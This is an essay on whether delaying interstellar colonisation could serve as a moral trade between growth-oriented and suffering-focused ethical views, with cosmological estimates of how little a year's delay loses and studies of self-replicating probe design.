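# What It Costs to Delay Cosmic Expansion, and What the Delay Could Buy in a Bargain

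## The proposed trade and the parties to it

Interstellar expansion means sending self-copying probes or settlers to other stars and galaxies and using the resources there. Nobody can do it yet, but philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether and how soon a civilisation that could expand should do so, because the choice might determine most of the future of life that began on Earth. One side counts every unused star as a loss. The other fears that expansion would multiply suffering far beyond anything Earth has known, and wants to delay it until somebody can guarantee the welfare of the beings it creates.

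The two demands may be compatible, though they look opposed. On the standard picture of the cosmos, a year's delay reduces what a civilisation could eventually reach by only a minute share. Perhaps the first side could agree to the second side's wait, lose almost nothing, and get something in return.

### Expansion and the people who want it

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) uses "colonising space" to mean creating self-sustaining colonies there, eventually including some outside the solar system. From here on, "expansion" means only colonising space outside the solar system, so a town on Mars does not count.

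Most writers picture the vehicle as a von Neumann probe, a machine that arrives somewhere, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), an essay on the interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams, describes such a probe as hypothetical and far beyond present abilities. A Mars rover cannot even grow, as the simplest bacterium does.

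A probe's ability to copy itself matters more than its engine. If each probe makes two more, thirty rounds of copying yield about a billion probes, and the sender has to build only one. The first launch is therefore a very large decision. Jordan Stone, in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), argues that a craft sent to settle a single star system would probably start a self-propagating expansion.

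Growth-oriented values are views on which a larger flourishing civilisation is better, so unused stars and galaxies are a loss. The clearest case is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them and counts an unused star as a loss because its energy could have supported an enormous number of good lives. People who hold such views speak of "astronomical waste". *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines the term as the value lost by delaying the efficient use of the universe's resources. The entry also warns that writers often use the term to mean the loss if expansion fails altogether. A party asked to accept a delay will want to know which of these losses it risks.

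People who aren't utilitarians can also have reasons to expand into space. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, note that biocentric ethics, which values life whether or not it feels anything, supports spreading life both to make more of it and to protect it from extinction on Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why astronomers see no alien civilisations, gives a version of the insurance argument that doesn't depend on valuing size. Even a civilisation that uses nearly all its resources at home has reason to put a small share into backups elsewhere, since one catastrophe can destroy anything kept in one place. Someone who wants insurance would judge a delay quite differently from a total utilitarian, because they need the first few backups sent out soon but may not care about the billionth galaxy, which a total utilitarian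 values as much as the first.

### What the other side fears

Suffering-focused values give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes them as a family of views and stresses that most are pluralist, meaning they allow that other things matter too. It illustrates their shared intuition with a traveller who could either bring a million happy beings into existence on an empty planet or go to another planet and make a thousand miserable beings happy. Many people would go to the thousand first, although the empty planet offers a thousand times as many happy lives. On some of these views, no amount of happiness can counterbalance suffering at the level of torture, so trillions of good lives could not make up for a few unbearable ones.

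Their most concrete fear is directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with life. A sender would launch small capsules of microbes at lifeless planets that could support life, and the microbes would then evolve there. Soryl and Sandberg think that humans could soon attempt this and might succeed. They also warn that if sentient animals evolve in the resulting biospheres, the project could create suffering on an astronomical scale. The worry is based on the lives of wild animals on Earth, most of which are born in large broods and die soon afterwards, often painfully. On a seeded planet, this could continue for hundreds of millions of years with nobody there to intervene. Sandberg concludes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that, judged by welfare, a planet is better left lifeless if natural evolution would bring more suffering than happiness. A biocentrist would still consider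 seeding that planet an achievement.

Brian Tomasik's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014) lists terraforming Mars and creating virtual worlds, along with panspermia, as possible sources of such suffering. His broader *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) gives more weight to computation than to biology. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilisation that harvested much more of it could run vast numbers of simulated animals or people, as well as useful algorithms similar enough to pain processes to involve suffering. Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces.

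That figure is one person's guess, and it counts only suffering, not happiness. A growth-oriented reader could accept it and still favor expansion, believing that the happiness would outweigh the suffering. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh outcomes, and parties who weigh outcomes differently have something to trade.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In the simplest cases, each party ends up better off by its own moral values. In his main example, Victoria and Paul are friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor, thinks animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income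 to fight poverty.

Neither person has persuaded the other of anything, but the deal is good for both because each gives up little compared with what the other gains. Paul likes many vegetarian dishes, so he loses only a little convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to the cause he cares about most. Victoria would never have given that much to reduce poverty for its own sake, but this modest sum roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

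Ord adds two conditions. Each party refuses any offer that leaves it worse off than it would be with no deal, the outcome bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Each also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, so Victoria has to believe that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway.

The proposed trade replaces Paul's diet with delay. Growth-oriented parties would wait before expanding, and in return suffering-focused parties would accept the later expansion and stop trying to prevent it. Tomasik suggested a similar bargain in which growth-oriented parties would offer safeguards against suffering instead of a delay.

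Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, illustrates how large such gains could be. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable utopia and a minority wants to maximise total well-being. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other accessible galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wants. The essay also lists differing attitudes to time as a reason to trade, since a party that does not mind when it receives something can let an impatient one go first. But it argues that trade is less promising between views that do not discount the future and that value resources linearly, so that twice the galaxies are twice as good. If each wants all the galaxies for its own highly specific purpose, splitting them creates little that both can enjoy. Many growth-oriented views are linear in this way.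 Delay has an advantage here because it transfers no galaxies to anyone.

It is harder to trust that a promise to wait would change what the growth-oriented side does, because some people on that side already want to wait. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* describes Ord's proposal for a Long Reflection, in which humanity would plan together for a long time before transforming the universe on a galactic scale. Anyone who would have waited that long anyway gives up nothing by promising to. The trade can therefore only concern waiting longer than that, or waiting on terms that the growth-oriented side would not have chosen.

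### What "delay" can mean

People who discuss delay often have different things in mind, and the differences are large enough to change the price.

Delay, in the plain sense, means a *later launch*. Nothing leaves until some date, and a few more galaxies move out of reach in the meantime. Nobody has done anything irreversible, so every choice about what to send remains open.

*Slower travel* sacrifices much more, though it sounds like a milder version of the same thing. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) shows that the distance a craft can ultimately cover, with the expansion of space factored out, is proportional to the speed it maintains. A fleet permanently held to half the speed it could manage therefore reaches half as far in every direction, and so loses seven eighths of the volume it could have reached. In exchange, the people at home have longer to send a signal after a craft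 already on its way.

A third possibility is to *launch now and create no minds on arrival*. Probes would travel at full speed, secure the stars they reach, and leave them empty for the time being. The growth-oriented side could still reach just as many stars and would lose only the starlight emitted during the pause. Nobody seems to have worked this out as a bargaining position. The closest proposal is in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, where probes sent by an ethically cautious civilisation observe living worlds without landing, use airless bodies for materials, and avoid seeding life unless the target is sterile. A suffering-focused party would object to that last exception, since sterile planets are the ones that panspermia would fill. According to the essay at Centauri Dreams, the first star-crossing craft will probably carry machine intellects, and a probe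 with a mind in it would break the agreement before it arrived. The agreement would also depend on machines obeying an instruction for millions of years, through many generations of copies.

The remaining sense is *waiting until a test is met*. For example, Caleb Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) opposes irreversible colonisation "unless and until" someone has demonstrated robust constraints that would limit suffering. Irreversible colonisation, as Peppiatt uses the term, includes seeding planets with microbes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and releasing von Neumann probes. He excludes settlement within the solar system because he thinks people could govern it more reliably.

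He demands a conditional delay, which ends only when an agreed test has been met. A fixed-term delay ends on an agreed date, whatever anyone has learned by then. The distinction applies to the other forms as well. For example, probes could leave distant stars empty for ten thousand years, or until the people at home are satisfied. With a fixed term, the growth-oriented side knows the most it can lose before it signs, while the suffering-focused side gets time but no assurance about what follows. With a condition, the suffering-focused side gets that assurance, but the growth-oriented side no longer knows its maximum loss. Expansion may come next century or never, depending on how hard the test turns out to be and who judges it. If the test is impossible to pass, a party that agreed to delayed expansion has agreed to failed expansion. The parties could also combine the two by setting a test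 with a final date, after which expansion may go ahead even if the test has not been met.

One premise of Peppiatt's argument is that colonisation "can be postponed without forgoing comparable benefits". This is very plausible for a wait of a thousand years, but his test sets no limit on how long the wait could be, and the premise is false for an endless wait, at least for anyone with growth-oriented values.

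### Three galaxies, or one part in five billion

Lake Superior holds about 12,000 cubic kilometres of water. If someone pumped out enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool, the absolute loss would be two and a half million litres, which is a lot of water to a village with a dry well. The relative loss would be roughly one part in five billion of the lake, too little for any instrument on the shore to detect.

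The loss from delay can be measured in absolute or relative terms. Absolute loss is the number of stars, galaxies or potential lives forgone, and relative loss is the share of everything still reachable that is forgone. Ord estimates that a one-year delay loses three whole galaxies, or about one part in five billion of the affectable universe, the region that a signal sent now at the speed of light could ever reach. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that the relative loss is what matters.

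Whether he is right depends on whether the benefit offered in return for delay is local or improves the prospects of the whole future, even slightly. Suppose the suffering-focused party offered, in return for one year's wait, every charitable donation on Earth for the next century. Someone who values each galaxy equally should refuse, because the donations would do a fixed amount of good on Earth, worth far less than the three galaxies lost by waiting. Now suppose the same party offered to drop its opposition, and that this raised the odds of successful expansion by one part in a million. The value of that concession grows with the amount that expansion could reach. It is worth about 5,000 years of waiting, so the same person should gladly accept a one-year delay in exchange.

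The party receiving the delay must measure its benefit as a fraction, just as the party granting it measures its loss. If a year's wait changes only the number of galaxies reached, it also reduces eventual suffering by about one part in five billion. For suffering-focused parties, then, nearly all the value of a wait must come from what somebody learns or secures during it. If nobody learns or secures anything, the wait is close to worthless as a concession, however little the other side loses by granting it.

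The trade therefore depends on several conditions. The yearly loss must be as small as the standard figure and stay small for as long as the parties plan to wait. It matters whether a signal could overtake a probe already in flight, since recalling probes might then partly substitute for launching later, and whether a rival civilisation would take the stars that a patient one left alone. Growth-oriented people may not all count their losses as shares of the whole. The trade also depends on whether waiting would make anyone better able to guarantee the welfare of new minds. If it would, the suffering-focused side must still be able to offer enough in return, and each side must be able to trust the other to keep a promise that might have to hold for thousands of years.

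## Cosmological calculations of what a year of delay loses

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives. Ord calculated that a whole year of delay loses one part in five billion of everything still reachable. The two estimates don't conflict, because Bostrom's is an absolute number of lives and Ord's is a proportion.

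### From stars to lives

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power a planet-sized computer. An existing estimate gives such a computer 10⁴² operations a second, or 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and he thought simulating convincing surroundings for it would not take much more.

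Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once. If each lives for about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is a few times 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. If an average star could sustain ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives.

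The two answers differ by a factor of ten thousand trillion. Bostrom didn't think this mattered, because either number was large enough for his argument. His argument also depends on the lives being worth living, which he assumed. Someone who expects most of them to be wretched can use the same calculation to argue for waiting.

Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some years or decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support. An existential catastrophe, one that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripples its prospects, wastes nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He gave no detailed derivation, but the figure follows if galaxies stay usable for at least a billion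 years, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion.

The number of lives lost also depends heavily on how large a region is counted. Ord estimates that the affectable universe has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom counted. Including them all multiplies both the lives lost per second and the total number of lives the stars could support by that factor, so the share lost per second does not change.

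### One light year off the radius

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding. Cosmologists track this expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between groups have doubled. They also use comoving distance, which divides out the expansion, so a distant galaxy's comoving distance from us stays roughly constant.

A light signal that leaves today crosses one comoving light year in its first year. When space has stretched to twice its present scale, the same signal will cross only half a comoving light year per year, because each comoving light year will have become two ordinary ones. The distance it will ever cover is the sum of these shrinking steps:

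R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from the moment of launch to the infinite future.

Whether R is finite depends on how quickly space stretches. In ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, the expansion accelerates because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that keeps the same density as space grows. Distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The yearly steps will then halve over the same period, and their sum approaches a limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on approaches one. For a signal sent now, the limit is 16.5 billion light years. Nothing sent from Earth today can reach a galaxy beyond it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond that limit.

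A signal that leaves next year loses the first light year of its journey, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year, from 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is about three times as large, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. He estimates that the region contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, so the loss is roughly three galaxies a year. This is an average, because galaxies come in groups and clusters, and a whole cluster becomes unreachable together.

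These galaxies lie at the edge of the region, and a traveller who left today at the speed of light would take an almost unlimited time to reach them. On Ord's figures, that traveller could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. A year's delay therefore loses the galaxies that a civilisation would have reached last. It also makes every other arrival later, by about a year for nearby galaxies and by more for distant ones, because the expansion of space widens the gap between an early ship and a late one.

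A party that agrees to a long wait loses nearly the same fraction of the remaining affectable universe each year. Each later year of delay reduces a signal's reach by a smaller comoving distance, but the comoving distance it can still cover has also shrunk. Ord calculates that the remaining reach, measured in ordinary light years at the time of launch, will grow slightly from 16.5 billion and level off at about 17.3 billion. The yearly loss therefore falls from one part in 5.5 billion to one part in 5.8 billion and levels off too. In effect, the affectable universe shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of about four billion years.

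Ord's own table gives the share of reachable galaxies that each delay would lose:

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

By the time given in the final row, the only galaxies within reach will be the 55 of the Local Group, which gravity holds together around the Milky Way and Andromeda. The percentages are much the same for any travel speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. A wait of ten thousand years, about twice as long as writing has existed, would lose about two parts in a million.

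Ord finds that it takes 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the affectable universe. Bostrom considered a delay of "over 10 million years" worthwhile if it reduced risk by one percentage point, so Ord's figure would justify a delay about five times as long as Bostrom's minimum. A delay of 10 million years would lose only about 0.2 per cent.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point also increases a civilisation's expected reach by more than 1 per cent if survival is in doubt. If a civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of surviving long enough to expand, raising that to 51 per cent increases its expected reach by 2 per cent, which would justify waiting about 100 million years. At 90 per cent, the same extra point would justify waiting about 60 million. A civilisation in greater danger should therefore accept a longer delay for each point of safety, provided that the delay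 does make it safer.

### A bound from the age of the universe

In an April 2013 blog post, the researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar answer with hardly any cosmology, and the EA Forum entry on astronomical waste repeats his argument. The universe has existed for at least ten billion years. If natural processes were destroying its potential value at much more than one part in ten billion a year, they would presumably have destroyed most of it by now. So before looking at any evidence, one should expect a yearly loss of no more than about one part in ten billion.

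This argument assumes that the loss has been fairly steady and isn't about to speed up, so it would miss a process that started recently. Dark energy comes close to being such a process, since the expansion of the universe slowed for about 7.5 billion years before it began to accelerate. The argument also covers only natural processes. We can't use the age of the stars to predict what a young civilisation might do to itself, or what another civilisation might take.

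Ord's figure of one part in 5.5 billion a year is nearly twice Christiano's limit, and the loss appears to have been faster in the past. A signal sent at the Big Bang could eventually have travelled 62.9 billion light years, compared with 16.5 billion for one sent now. The volume within reach has fallen to about 2 per cent of its original size, and two thirds of the original volume went out of reach in the first billion years. Averaged over the universe's history, the loss has been about one part in 3.4 billion a year.

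Most of the original reach vanished before anyone was around to use it, though Christiano's argument roughly implies that this should not have happened. His figure is therefore not a strict limit, but it is a good rough guess, within a factor of about three of the detailed answer. It also somewhat eases the worry that Ord's small number depends on one delicate piece of physics.

### Stars that burn with nobody there

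Delay loses both the galaxies that drift out of reach and the starlight that goes unused in the galaxies that remain within reach.

How much energy a year's delay wastes depends on what a civilisation can use as fuel. If it can use only starlight, it loses a year's output from every star. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes about one part in ten billion of its lifetime supply, the same order as the loss from expansion. The smallest stars, red dwarfs, burn for trillions of years, so a year's delay wastes a much smaller share of their supply.

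A civilisation that could turn matter into energy without relying on stars would lose little by leaving starlight uncollected. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. Ord likewise puts the figure below 0.1 per cent, and notes that matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about eighty times what the same mass would emit in a star. With that technology, settlers could arrive after every star had burned out and still find more than 99.9 per cent of the stars' mass-energy. Nobody knows how to build such a power station, though, and a growth-oriented party that doubts anyone ever will should count the starlight as a real loss.

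Matter is also lost to black holes and galactic winds. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that black holes currently swallow about 2.5 per cent of the material that goes into forming stars. That matter can never be used for building, though it may still be usable as fuel. Winds from newborn stars and active galactic centres blow some gas out of galaxies, probably less than 4 per cent in large ones. These processes take millions or billions of years, so they add little to the loss from a delay of centuries.

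### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg and colleagues go further and suggest that a patient civilisation would gain from saving its energy. They start from Landauer's principle, which states that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer sheds its heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results and then retracing its steps, but it must still erase bits to correct errors.

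The radiation left over from the Big Bang is the coldest natural environment available over the long run. It is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum near 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A unit of energy saved until then could power about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it could today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth used then could power more computation than the entire observable universe used now.

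The paper calls this strategy aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through hot summers, and offers it as a reason why we see no aliens. A civilisation would expand early, secure its raw materials and then go quiet. This would suit one version of the trade very well. A growth-oriented party that wanted as many simulated lives as possible would gladly leave distant stars empty for a trillion years if its probes could claim them first, but it would object to a late launch as much as before.

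Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting gains nothing in a universe like ours. A computer could shed its disorder into a cold object instead of the background radiation, which the sleeping civilisation assumes it must use. An engine running on the heat that flows from a hot object to the cold one could clear the computer's memory and push the resulting disorder into the cold object, so the temperature of the background radiation wouldn't matter.

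The computer uses up negentropy, which measures how far a system is from complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature, and the computer can keep erasing errors until the hot and cold objects it uses reach the same temperature. Since the present universe is full of things at different temperatures, a civilisation could compute now without sacrificing anything later. Waiting would help only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and run that matter down to a uniform temperature. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the background gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can, including otherwise useless matter.

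Their objection seems right to me as physics, and Ord, who describes the possible gain, treats it only as an upper limit because real computers may be unable to work at such temperatures. But both accounts imply that waiting to use matter loses little or nothing once somebody has secured it and stopped it from running down. Until then, delay loses resources because stars go on burning and galaxies go on receding.

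### If dark energy is weakening

Everything so far, apart from Christiano's argument, relies on dark energy's density staying constant forever. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If the density is constant, w is −1. If w is higher than −1, dark energy thins out as space expands. Once w rises above −1/3, dark energy no longer makes the expansion accelerate.

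In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published signs that w may be changing. DESI measures a faint regularity in the spacing of galaxies, left by sound waves in the early universe. Because physicists know the original length of these waves, the spacing works as a ruler for how much space has stretched at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports only a weak preference for changing dark energy, 1.7σ, from the galaxy map alone. Adding measurements of the background radiation raised it to 3.1σ. (If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 attempts. Physicists usually ask for 5σ before they announce a discovery.)

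Type Ia supernovae provide another check. These exploding stars all reach nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness reveals their distance. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that when supernovae were combined with DESI's data, the evidence for changing dark energy ranged from 2.8σ to 4.2σ depending on the supernova catalogue. That spread made people suspicious of the catalogues. The 4.2σ result used the catalogue from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, and *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) notes that a recalibration of that survey's supernovae has since weakened the signal.

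There are still signs, however, that dark energy is not constant. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the background radiation, and found a 3.0σ departure from constant dark energy, or 2.6σ without the supernovae. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two older catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae, finds a 3.3σ departure by one statistical method but only a weak preference for one by another.

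In the newest and most sceptical analysis, *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, Efstathiou (2026) combined DESI's distances with the updated supernova catalogues and found preferences for changing dark energy of 1.6σ and 2.0σ. The second fell to 0.25σ when he removed the nearest supernovae, which other telescopes had observed. He points out that a brightness mismatch of about one hundredth of a magnitude between near and distant supernovae is enough to affect the result. His tests leave out the background radiation, so they don't directly contradict the 3σ results, but he thinks small errors in the background radiation data could also imitate changing dark energy. He sees no compelling case yet that dark energy changes. Other cosmologists disagree. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*,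 that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently from what theory predicts.

Calculating the loss from delay does not require settling this dispute. A signal that leaves a year late loses one light year of reach, however dark energy behaves later. The future of dark energy affects only R, the total distance the signal could have covered, and the relative loss is three light years divided by R. Weaker dark energy would increase R and so reduce the relative loss from each year of delay.

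*The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) calculates how far a rocket could travel for different constant values of the dark energy equation-of-state parameter, w. If w is −1, the rocket could reach galaxies whose light has stretched by a factor of up to 2.7 on its way to us. If w is −0.6, that factor rises to 84, which includes nearly every galaxy ever observed. The limit is then about two and a half times as far away in comoving distance, and the loss from each year of delay falls to about one part in 14 billion. If w is −1/3 or higher, a traveller with unlimited time could reach any galaxy.

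The recent surveys allow w to change, using the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the scale of cosmic distances relative to today. The present value of w is w₀, and wₐ describes how w has changed as space has stretched. Abbott and colleagues get w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. If the formula also holds in the future, w passes −1/3 by the time distances have grown by about 80 per cent. Acceleration would then end, the reachable region would become unlimited, and a year's delay would lose no galaxies for good.

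That would be very good news for a growth-oriented party, but the formula is only a convenient way to fit past observations. It implies that by the time distances have tripled, dark energy will be thinning out faster than light does, and there is no particular reason to believe this. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) illustrates the risk of bold extrapolation. It predicts with more than 5σ confidence that the expansion will stop suddenly, a far stronger claim than any in the surveys' own results.

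Even an unlimited region might not provide unlimited resources. Ord observes that most matter will probably have decayed before travellers could reach the most distant places, and that other civilisations would eventually claim some of the resources. Delay would then leave travellers less time before these deadlines, rather than putting galaxies beyond a horizon.

Fading dark energy could also bring a much harsher deadline. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, modelled dark energy as a field that slowly rolls towards its lowest energy. If that lowest energy is negative, the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses. Their fit gave a 93.8 per cent probability to a negative minimum, a figure that Gialamas (2026) repeats in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*. The percentage holds only if dark energy behaves like the field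 in this model, and it depends on the data and starting assumptions used in the fit, so it doesn't mean that the universe will probably collapse.

If the universe were to collapse, a year of delay would lose more than three light years divided by R, because everyone would also have a year less to use whatever they reached. A crude estimate ignores the stretching of space and assumes that settlers spread at the speed of light and that everything ends 20 billion years from now. The number of galaxies they reach, multiplied by the years they have in each, then grows with the fourth power of the time available. A one-year delay therefore loses four parts in 20 billion, or one part in five billion again.

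If w instead stays below −1, dark energy would grow denser and eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which cosmologists call the Big Rip. Ord notes that a civilisation in such a universe might have much less time and would have to be less patient. The recent fits, however, favour a present-day w above −1.

Under any of these possibilities, a short wait would lose very little of what a civilisation could reach. For a thousand-year delay to lose even 1 per cent, R would have to be only 300,000 light years, about three times the width of the Milky Way, whereas the standard figure is 55,000 times larger.

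### Costs outside the cosmology

The yearly loss counts against an agreement only if someone would otherwise have launched. The calculations assume that the galaxies will still be unclaimed when a late expedition arrives, and they do not establish what each galaxy is worth.

For a growth-oriented party, though, the largest loss could easily come from the dangers of waiting. A civilisation confined to one planetary system might destroy itself or suffer a natural disaster before it expands. Suppose the chance of this is one in a million each year, and that expansion would have removed the danger. A year's delay then loses a millionth of everything the civilisation could expect to achieve, about 5,500 times as much as it loses through receding galaxies. Over ten thousand years, it would lose about 1 per cent to this risk, compared with two parts in a million to the expansion of space. Settlements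 elsewhere in the solar system could reduce the risk, and the proposed trade would allow them.

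## Studies of interstellar probes: slower travel, later launch and recall

Ord's figures cover what a civilisation could reach at a steady speed, but not what it would have to build first. They also assume a single launch date. A civilisation that wanted to postpone settlement could launch later, fly more slowly, or launch at once and rely on calling the probes back. These options differ greatly in what the civilisation would give up.

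### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked how hard it would be to send a self-copying probe to every reachable galaxy. They used exploratory engineering, which means designing things that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate anything people can do. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so they thought a 30-gram machine, including its artificial intelligence, might land on an asteroid and copy itself. They took a 500-tonne design from 1980 as a cautious upper limit on the mass.

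The energy comes from the Sun. Machines take Mercury apart and turn half of it into thin mirrors, which orbit the Sun and focus its light on generators. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels uses up the planet in 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then throw the probes towards their targets. Each probe needs to carry fuel only for stopping, and the efficiency of its engine limits how fast it can travel.

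| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

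The launch times assume that all the power from the mirrors goes into launching. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's, partly because they include only bright galaxies.

Even the slowest launch in the table would lose only about two parts in a million of the affectable universe. A civilisation that had agreed to wait could build its mirrors in the solar system while it waited, then launch everything in an afternoon.

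An agreement is also easy to break when a launch takes little of the available energy. Ord puts humanity's present power use at 12 trillion watts. With the 50% efficient launcher that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, launching one fusion probe would take all of that power for nearly five years. That is an enormous amount of energy today but a trivial amount for anyone with a share in a dismantled planet, and a single self-copying probe is enough to start an expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg expect small groups to come closer to launching on their own as energy becomes more abundant, and they name total utilitarians as one group that might want to.

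They consider their assumptions about dust and engine efficiency the weakest part of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy to make sure that one arrives. If space held ten times as many large grains, leaving the Local Group would become difficult. A growth-oriented party that expected this difficulty should think it would lose even less by delaying, because the Local Group's galaxies aren't receding from us. A late expedition would lose some of their starlight but could still reach all of them.

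### Half the speed, an eighth of the galaxies

Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a fleet travelling at half its maximum speed loses about 87 per cent of the volume it could have reached. By Ord's estimates, a ten-billion-year delay loses less, about 80 per cent. Reducing speed by a third of one per cent loses as much as waiting 50 million years.

This cube law applies to ships that maintain their speed, but the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. According to Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years if it coasts all the way. If it stops every billion years to accelerate again, it can reach 7.5 billion, which is more than six times the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so speed matters even more for them than the cube law implies. Launching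 them at 50 rather than 99 per cent of light speed cuts the number of galaxies they can reach by 97 per cent.

Replacing fusion engines with antimatter ones multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by more than five. A civilisation with only fusion probes could therefore wait about ten billion years for antimatter probes and still reach as many galaxies as it would by launching the fusion probes immediately.

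Slow travel sacrifices much less if the speed limit applies only near home. Sandberg shows that a civilisation trying to make its last arrival as early as possible should send its nearby probes slowly and save the energy for distant ones. A limit of 10 per cent of light speed inside the Milky Way would still let settlers cross the galaxy in about a million years. It would put no distant galaxy out of reach, as long as probes bound for other galaxies were exempt. But nearly all the stars are in other galaxies, so a suffering-focused party would gain little from such a limit by itself.

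Energy also limits speed. Sandberg assumes that a civilisation can convert matter completely into energy. If it then makes 60 per cent of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes can reach 80 per cent of light speed. If it makes only 27 per cent into probes, they can reach 96 per cent.

A civilisation that gathers more fuel before a long journey may arrive sooner. In Sandberg's example, one group controls most of a solar system's resources and reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer rival would need 361 years if it left at once, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first spends some years collecting material from its surroundings.

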